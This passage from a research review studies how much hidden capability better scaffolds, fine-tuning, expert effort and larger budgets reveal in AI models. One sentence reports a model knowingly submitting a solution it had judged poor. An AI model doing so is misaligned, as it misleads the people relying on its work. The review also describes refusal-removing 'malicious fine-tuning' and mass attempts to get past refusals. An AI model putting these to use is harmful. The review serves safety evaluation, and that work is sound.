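*ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct example of a cheap test repeated through a run. It describes an open model with 7.4 billion parameters from Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. General pretraining used about 4.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training used another 0.6 trillion, with more reasoning problems, instructions and logs of agents at work.

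The ZGCM team prompted 54 checkpoints from general pretraining without tuning them. It also applied the same short supervised fine-tune to a series of milestone checkpoints, from general pretraining to the end of mid-training, and ran the same benchmarks on each. The table compares some of these scores with the released model's.

| Benchmark | Untuned, end of general pretraining | Short fine-tune, end of general pretraining | Short fine-tune, end of mid-training | Released model |
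|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 38.4 | 35.8 | 74.1 | 97.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 43.5 | 43.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 59.5 | 44.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | – | 29.6 | 72.6 | 75.4 |

The untuned scores are averages over the last five checkpoints of general pretraining, on slightly different tests. The mathematics score comes from only 50 problems of a similar benchmark, and the knowledge score from a sample of 1,425 questions. The coding score comes from the original HumanEval, which checks answers less thoroughly than HumanEval+. Small differences between the first two columns are therefore not meaningful.

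Even so, the short fine-tune revealed no extra ability at the end of general pretraining. On MMLU it scored 15 points below plain prompting. Sampling error on 1,425 questions is about 1.3 points, so it can't explain the drop. Different prompts might explain it, or the fine-tune may have interfered with knowledge the model already had. Either way, a developer who replaced prompting with this fine-tune would have underestimated the checkpoint.

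Between the end of general pretraining and the end of mid-training, the MATH-500 score after the short fine-tune rose from 35.83% to 74.12%. The last checkpoint got three epochs of fine-tuning where the earlier ones got two, which probably helped it, since Qi and colleagues found that mathematics scores in their models kept rising until about eight epochs. One more epoch seems unlikely to have doubled the score, but its contribution is unknown. The ZGCM team treats the series as diagnostic rather than as a matched comparison.

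Mid-training added only about 14% more training tokens, so a team that scheduled its tests by training compute alone could easily have run none during this stage. The direct tests had also given little warning, at least on general knowledge, where the untuned model's MMLU score rose only 2.6 points over the last 1.7 trillion tokens of general pretraining. Its coding score rose 7 points over the same period.

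Comparing the short fine-tune with the released model gives an elicitation gap for the end of mid-training, since both started from essentially the same weights. The gap was about 1 point on MMLU, 3 on IFEval, 16 on HumanEval+ and 23 on MATH-500. In log-odds, the HumanEval+ and MATH-500 gaps are 1.2 and 2.5. The released model had a much longer supervised fine-tune on 4.9 million examples, many with written-out reasoning. The team also experimented with reinforcement learning, but the published scores come from the version without it.

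The gap is much larger on harder mathematics. Elsewhere, the report gives more results for a model that is probably the last short fine-tune, since their scores match to two decimal places on every benchmark they share. This model solved 3 of the 30 problems (10%) in AIME 2025, a difficult competition for school students, while the released model averaged 73%. If the two are the same model, the short fine-tune reached 76% of the released model's score on MATH-500 and 14% on AIME.

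Much of this difference probably comes from reasoning at length. The 10% came from a model tuned to answer directly. After training on a mixture of direct answers and worked reasoning, a later version solved 43% even when it had to answer without visible reasoning. The released model could write up to 258,048 tokens before answering. These versions also differed in the amount and choice of training data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they suggest that a short fine-tune on direct answers is a poor test of a model that someone will later train to reason.

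The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects scores. What appears to be the same run used about 2.08 million examples with little filtering. When the team kept only the best 1.145 million, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose by 10 points, while HumanEval+ fell by 6. Differences this large can hide or mimic several weeks of progress, so a developer who changes the fine-tuning data during a run can no longer compare the checkpoints.

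The gap at the end of general pretraining can't be calculated from these figures, because the 61-point difference between 35.8 and 97.1 also includes what the released model learned in mid-training.

### Can more pretraining make a fixed fine-tune less reliable?

Using the same fine-tune at every checkpoint may not be a fair comparison, because checkpoints may respond to it differently. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-1B kept improving on direct tests up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion one, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens. They chose the best fine-tuning rate for each checkpoint,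 so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the loss.

The reversal did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, also tested up to 3 trillion tokens. That model may not have trained long enough, since it reached only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's results began to decline at about 2,500. The decline in OLMo-1B may also have another cause. Its checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, which could itself have made the later ones harder to tune, as Yano and colleagues' results suggest.

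To remove that problem, Springer and colleagues trained tiny models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and every model completed its own schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also damaged those models more. The benefits of more pretraining outweighed the damage at first, but beyond some point more pretraining made the tuned model worse.

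A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ². It also gives later noise another pattern to disturb, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of input dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. The net change in error is

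2dγ²σ − σ²

The change is negative, meaning the disturbed network improves, as long as σ is greater than 2dγ². Once only weaker patterns remain, learning each one makes the disturbed network worse. Larger disturbances make this point come earlier. This matches the experiments, where damage appeared earlier at higher fine-tuning rates. Real language models are far more complicated, so the calculation explains the mechanism but doesn't predict when the damage will start.

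Retuning the learning rate for every checkpoint helps only partly. Even with retuning, long pretraining eventually worsened the tiny models' performance on the fine-tuned task for two of six datasets, and the fine-tuned models' ability to predict ordinary text for four. A lower rate protects what the model already knows but also limits how much it can learn from fine-tuning.

This gives some reason to expect a fixed short fine-tune to understate the capability of late checkpoints more than that of early ones. The elicitation gap need not widen, though, because full post-training also changes the weights, often by more, so its score may suffer too. The gap would widen if specialists could avoid damage that the short fine-tune causes, for instance by mixing some original pretraining data into later training. A developer should at least try several fine-tuning learning rates at each checkpoint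 and record the best result.

### Which gaps carry over?

The *EvoLM* experiments provide a small test of whether a measured gap can be reused. Qi and colleagues pretrained models on different numbers of tokens, then trained each on another 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They tested each model after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and again after further reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems each solved in one attempt.

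| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Supervised fine-tune only | With reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 | 6.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 5.8 |

The gain from reinforcement learning hardly changed. For the smaller model, it was 5.9 points at 80 billion tokens. Adding that gain to the model's later fine-tuned scores would have predicted 18.7% at 160 billion tokens, where the actual score was 17.5%, and 20.0% at 320 billion, where it was 20.1%. For the larger model, reusing the first gain would have given an error of only 1.4 points, even though its fine-tuned score nearly doubled. These results are encouraging, but they come from separate complete runs rather than checkpoints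 of one run, and the models were weak and their post-training modest.

The gain was much less stable when the *kind* of pretraining data changed. Without the extra mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes made the one-billion-parameter model worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning alone. The gain tended to grow as Qi and colleagues added more of this text. A gap measured before a mathematics-heavy stage would therefore have been a poor guide to the gap after it. The same concern applies to the jump during ZGCM-1's mid-training, and to any run that introduces agent logs or specialist science late.

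A reasonable working rule, then, is to remeasure the gap whenever the data mixture or the learning-rate phase changes. The evidence for this rule comes from ordinary benchmarks and small models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. None of these five papers reports full post-training of many checkpoints from one frontier-scale run. Someone could run a smaller version of that experiment now, because the ZGCM team has released intermediate checkpoints along with its training code and data recipes.

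## How much more do experts find in a model that is already post-trained?

Someone who has a model's finished weights can still build a better scaffold, train the model further, or have skilled people work on it for weeks. When METR did such work on GPT-4, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Later attempts have produced gains ranging from zero to 80 points, and much of that variation seems to come from how well the first, modest test suited the model.

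### Commercial coding agents against plain ones

METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in one of two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, then the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

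Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, than METR has put into its plainer scaffolds, so METR's measurements could understate what models can do. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with METR's earlier measurements of the same models.

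Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. The researcher resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly what one would expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

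METR checked several ways the comparison could have been unfair. Where a product did much worse than METR's scaffold, METR read the logs, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. This check matters because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher if most failures are runs that hit a limit.

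The most likely explanation is that the companies built these products for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway.

In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion, one participant reports a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere, and the reply is that METR found no significant difference. METR thinks that small changes to both products might improve them moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better there, though probably not by more than a factor of two in time horizon. Underestimating the time horizon by a factor of two would still be a large error for a model close to a safety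 threshold.

### A harness that threw away the model's reasoning

A much larger effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent must work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent needs with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games completed.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (its word for scaffolds). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each reasoning-effort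 setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 to 80 points. The better harness also cost less at every setting. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the Standard harness's 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Measured by money spent on running the model, the higher scores therefore took less effort, and a tester could have spent far more on the Standard harness without learning what Astra could do.

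OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so on every turn the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

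METR's comparison and ARC Prize's are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that already worked, and the commercial ones added prompts, to-do lists and helper agents that the models did not need. ARC Prize's Standard harness lacked something that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on. Forgetting is also unusually harmful in the games, because the agent learns the rules only through its own earlier moves. In a software task, much of an agent's progress is probably saved in the files it has edited.

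ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness: it wants to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. A dangerous-capability test instead needs to measure how much one model can do, and a developer can measure that only if it knows how the model will handle tools and memory. The developer may not have decided this yet for a checkpoint in the middle of training.

### Further fine-tuning by a capable adversary

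Scaffolds don't change a model's weights, but someone who has the weights can. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe "malicious fine-tuning", which aims to remove the model's refusals and then make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

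They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

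The fine-tuned model did substantially better than the released model on many biology tests, mostly because the team had removed its refusals and given it a web browser. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat an approximate expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

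In cybersecurity, the intensive effort found very little extra capability. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither version solved any of the longer attack exercises without hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. Unlimited retries would have helped more, but the team extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once.

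Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much room for improvement was left. On the hacking tasks, the released model never refused, a browser rarely helped, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, that earlier reinforcement learning had already worked on. This suggests that the gap left after extensive post-training may be fairly small when a model already attempts the tasks fully. The gap can look large when the model refuses, as in the biology result, but a tester can remove much of that apparent gap by using a version that doesn't refuse.

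The study probably still underestimates the worst case. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills, the scaffolds were simple, and the team didn't restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The comparison with other open models is also uneven. Only gpt-oss received the malicious fine-tuning, so the others may have had more room to improve.

For its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR, an outside reviewer, read an early draft and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. These included training on biology data more like the protocol test and separating refusals from real inability. One correction was for an overestimate of performance in an earlier version of the protocol test. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that its team could carry out within 14 business days. It also did not ask METR to consider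 adversaries with more resources, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and then released the new weights.

### Outside experts with six days

METR's testing of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, shows how a short deadline limits what experts can conclude. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September.

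o1-preview did worse in METR's basic scaffold than models that were already public. It wrote sensible plans and good code in a single step, but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step, and the score rose to about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the changes mainly fixed a poor fit between o1-preview and the scaffold. The adapted agents also used o1-preview to advise other models, so their scores don't measure o1-preview's capability alone.

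METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. A few days of work had already improved its performance a lot, and only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a similar result three months later with an earlier checkpoint of o1. Tailoring the scaffold again improved performance significantly, to about the level of humans with two hours per attempt. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools provided. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training.

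A little arithmetic shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If an agent's success rate is s and 70% of its failures are spurious, fixing all of them could raise the rate to as much as

s + 0.7 × (1 − s)

An agent that scored 40% might therefore be capable of 82%. Some of the repaired runs would fail for other reasons, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a test that could understate capability by this much can't rule out much. OpenAI also described its dangerous-capability tests of o1 as a lower bound, even though they included custom training and scaffolds.

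Much expert red-teaming measures how often people can get past a model's refusals, not how useful its answers would be to a competent attacker. In the same system card, OpenAI describes a public contest to get o1 to produce forbidden content, in which about 6% of the attempts at harmful text succeeded.

More recent evidence suggests that outsiders find more than developers do, but there is little of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than tests before release had measured. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for using long, open-ended projects to get early warning of abilities that benchmarks miss. In one of its examples, a researcher, Carlini, used Claude agents to build a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, which took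 weeks of agent time and substantial scaffolding. Such projects can show that a result is possible, but they use very few trials and allow people to step in when an agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability under test, so they give no success rate to compare with an ordinary test's.

### Opening the task to a crowd

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI, tried a different way of getting more expert effort. It opened two hacking competitions to AI agents built by outside teams (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). Palisade had already found that first measurements could be far too low. An early report gave GPT-4o success rates of up to 40% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges, but Palisade reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

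For the first competition, which had a total prize fund of $7,500, the organizers chose 20 challenges, expecting their own agent, React&Plan, to solve about half. It solved 14, while four of the other six agents each solved 19. A tester who had relied on React&Plan would have measured 74% of the best agents' score.

More development time did not lead to more solved challenges. One of the teams that solved 19 of the 20 had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and another had spent 17. Palisade's own entry based on Claude Code, an off-the-shelf product to which it added a prompt for hacking challenges, also solved 19. But with only one challenge left unsolved, the competition couldn't have shown much difference between good and excellent agents.

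The second competition was harder, and scores varied more. The agent with 500 hours of work behind it solved 20 of 62 challenges, Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5, and React&Plan solved 2. Petrov and Volkov blame Palisade's poor results on a harness that couldn't interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Claude Code solved only about a quarter of the roughly 21 remaining challenges, so the harness may not have been its only problem. Petrov and Volkov also don't say which model each agent used, so some of the difference between teams could come from the models rather than the skill of the people using them.

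Prizes don't guarantee that the right experts will take part. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited joined. A developer would also find it hard to use an open contest for an unreleased checkpoint, because it would have to give many strangers access to a model whose dangers it doesn't yet know.

### When the model changed as well

Some before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence about elicitation because the model's weights changed between the two tests. In OpenAI's tests of o1-preview on school-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, a near-final version solved 26.7% and the final version solved 43.0%. Because both versions had the same name, someone who tested the first and then read the second's score might have attributed the 16-point gain to better prompting.

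RAND's studies of hacking by novices changed even more variables at once. In the first study, people who had up to eight hours and used August 2025 models as chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Because the models, the scaffold and the division of labour between human and machine had all changed, this result doesn't show what the 2025 models could have done with better elicitation. Running those older models in Claude Code would have answered that question.

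In another example, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW criticises this comparison, which it admits having made too, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 55 points higher than Sol's. Its best score in the other harness was another 37 points higher.

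### Do finished models hold a large untapped reserve?

Some people who work on AI safety believe that every released model can do much more than anyone has found. Companies move on to the next model before they have fully explored the last one, and users keep discovering better prompts, tools and sampling methods for years after release. If they are right, a model that passes a safety test today may already have the dangerous capabilities the test was meant to detect. This is especially serious for models with open weights, because the developer can't recall them.

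The usual reply is that better scaffolds rarely beat a new generation of models. METR's work on GPT-4 added only about a third as much as OpenAI's post-training had. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the harness that handicapped it, while Sol scored only 38.3% in the better one. Sol's result was also on the public games, where its ordinary score was higher than its official one. Many failures also look like failures of reasoning, which no prompt will fix. When an expert writes detailed instructions for one task, the result partly reflects the expert's intelligence.

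By contrast, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Anthropic's Opus 5 (official score 30.16%) completed every level of the same benchmark in Strands Agents' own harness. If ARC Prize confirmed this on the games used for the official score, a better harness would have raised Opus 5's score more than a newer model raised OpenAI's in the Standard harness. The result is so far an unconfirmed claim by a vendor about its own product, and some of the difference may come from an easier set of games.

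Even if the reply is right, it only partly reassures a safety team. A developer wants to know whether *this* model is below a dangerous level, and an improvement worth half a generation could push it above that level. A thief with stolen weights could also build a better scaffold without access to the company's next model.

A more useful version of the reply is that the amount of hidden capability probably depends on the task. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train models on coding and other tasks with checkable answers, so little may remain hidden there, as the small cybersecurity gains in the gpt-oss study suggest. Messier work, such as running a business or planning a long laboratory project, gets less of this training, so more may remain hidden. One rough way to allow for the difference is to assume that, with enough effort, the model could do as well on messy tasks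 as it already does on comparable tasks it was trained for. The main weakness of this method is that it's hard to decide which tasks are comparable.

Researchers could directly test another disagreement between the two sides. They could give a skilled team the best open-weight model from a year ago, along with today's scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, and measure how much of the gap to today's models the team closes. The team would not be allowed to train the model on newer models' answers.

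## Do returns to elicitation effort level off predictably?

Testers usually stop elicitation when time or money runs out, and must then judge what ten or a thousand times as much effort would have found. An effort curve, which plots the score against the effort spent, could help if its shape is regular enough to fit to low-effort measurements and extend. The best check is whether the fitted curve predicts results that were left out of the fit. Researchers have done this with some success for repeated attempts and for fine-tuning data. For longer runs, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the curve but still lists forecasting it as an open question. There is much less evidence on expert hours.

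### Three scores, two forecasts

Suppose a team gets a score of 20% after one hour of work on a checkpoint, 28% after 10 hours and 34% after 100. The first tenfold increase in effort added 8 points and the second added 6. If each gain is 0.75 of the one before, the score after n tenfold increases is

20 + 8 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) / (1 − 0.75)

This can never exceed 52%. But a straight line that rises by 7 points for every tenfold increase in effort also comes within 0.7 points of all three scores, and it doesn't level off.

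| Hours | Shrinking gains | 7 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| 10,000 | 41.9% | 48.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 46.3% | 62.3% |

If the team considers a score of 55% dangerous, the first curve predicts that the checkpoint will never reach it, while the second predicts that it will after about 100,000 hours. Testing for 1,000 hours wouldn't show which curve is right, because the forecasts still differ by less than 3 points there, and the standard error of a score near 40% on a test of 100 tasks is about 5 points.

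The million hours in the last row is about 500 years of full-time work for one person, but automated effort is much easier to increase than human effort. An attacker can multiply the number or length of attempts by a thousand just by paying for more computing.

### More attempts

Repeated attempts have the best-understood curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, start from a 2024 result by Brown and colleagues, who had language models try mathematics and coding problems up to 10,000 times each. Brown and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

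−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of tasks still unsolved. If b is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts that share by a factor of ten.

This is surprisingly slow. For a task with success rate p, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual tasks behave this way, and traced the slower overall curve to differences in success rate between tasks. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. A task with a 50% success rate would remain unsolved after 10 attempts only about once in a thousand times. The easy tasks are solved early, so later progress depends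 on a small number of very hard ones.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard tasks the benchmark contains, so a tester can't assume it will be the same on another benchmark. Some benchmarks have no such tail of hard tasks. In experiments that repeatedly tried to get past models' refusals, every harmful prompt succeeded against one small Llama model within the permitted number of attempts. The overall success rate rose faster than any power law, so assuming one would have led a tester to underestimate the risk.

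Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasts of success rates against held-out results. They had records of 10,000 attempts per problem on 100 to 200 problems from each of three sets, covering mathematics, programming contests and harmful requests. They fitted several forecasting methods to a small part of this data (10,000 attempts in total in one comparison) and predicted success rates for up to 1,000 attempts per problem.

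The usual method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the method assumes the estimates for different numbers of attempts are independent, but they come from the same data. Another is that the early slope may not last. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 90% after one attempt to 16% after ten, and a straight line through those points predicts that only 0.5% will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 5%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the unsolved share.

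Kazdan and colleagues instead modelled the success rates of individual problems:

1. Give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and among those to the one with the fewest attempts.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1, to the counts of successes and failures.
3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to predict pass@k.

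The first step concentrates effort on hard problems, which largely determine the results at high k. This method came closest to the true results across the models and problem sets. An extension of Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier method consistently underestimated success at high k.

A developer could use the beta method on a checkpoint today, but it has limits. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check success rates much below 1 in 10,000. The beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. A developer can't tell from a run of failures whether the model is incapable of a task or would manage it once in a million tries. This is a serious weakness for base models on complete software tasks,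 where Yu and colleagues reported that pass@k typically stays at zero.

### Longer attempts

When METR tested GPT-4, success rates levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Some newer models keep improving with a hundred times as many. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes joint experiments with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI kept such long runs going with a tool that compacts earlier work so that more of it fits in the model's context.

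AISI found that the success rate rose by about the same number of points each time it doubled the token budget, much like the straight line in the invented example. Around 8% of the tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The gains were larger for models released in or after November 2025 than for older ones. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that larger samples could shift the curves. (Its often-quotable jump from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is a hypothetical example, not a measurement.)

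Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550, which a large developer could afford for many checkpoints. But extending the line by ten more doublings would multiply the cost by about a thousand.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. They counted a curve as having reached a plateau if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a gain of less than about 0.3 points. The table compares the budgets testers typically use with the largest budgets in the study.

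| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain in points | Models that reached a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly the two oldest of six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Most of six |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | None of six |
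| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | All six |
| AISI's hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | None of ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Two of five |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical budgets were already large. In a follow-up post, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

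The two plateaus on The Last Ones probably have opposite causes. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested, seems to have been unable to get much further, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps on average. An earlier AISI evaluation found that Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's simulated attacks at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues used data from a newer checkpoint. A plateau measured on one checkpoint may therefore not apply to the next.

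Some of the flatness also comes from the testing procedure. A separate model stopped a run once it judged three successive answers to be equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended nearly all the unsuccessful runs, and few reached the 30-million limit. Over much of the right-hand side of that curve, most runs had already stopped, so that part doesn't show what models would achieve by continuing to work.

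### Why the token curve is often straight

AISI's follow-up post offers a partial explanation. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled human would take. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Agents need millions of tokens for a task that would take a human an hour, and billions for one that would take a week.

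With each larger budget, a model can therefore complete another group of longer tasks. If a benchmark contains similar numbers of one-hour, ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks, the score can rise by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

This also means that a curve can flatten because the benchmark lacks longer tasks. In another post, AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks takes a human 12 hours. The suite can't measure how well the models would do on a 100-hour task, however many tokens they get.

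AISI estimated how token budget affects the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it relies on extrapolating the fitted curve. Still, the difference is large and seems to be growing. Across models released over the past year, the trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

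A developer who keeps the same token limit from year to year may therefore miss more of each new model's capability. It could run a sample of tasks at several limits on every major checkpoint and raise the standard limit if scores are still rising at the highest limit tested. This would reveal when the limit is too low, but it wouldn't predict scores at untested limits. AISI says it is developing methods to forecast the results of larger runs from smaller ones.

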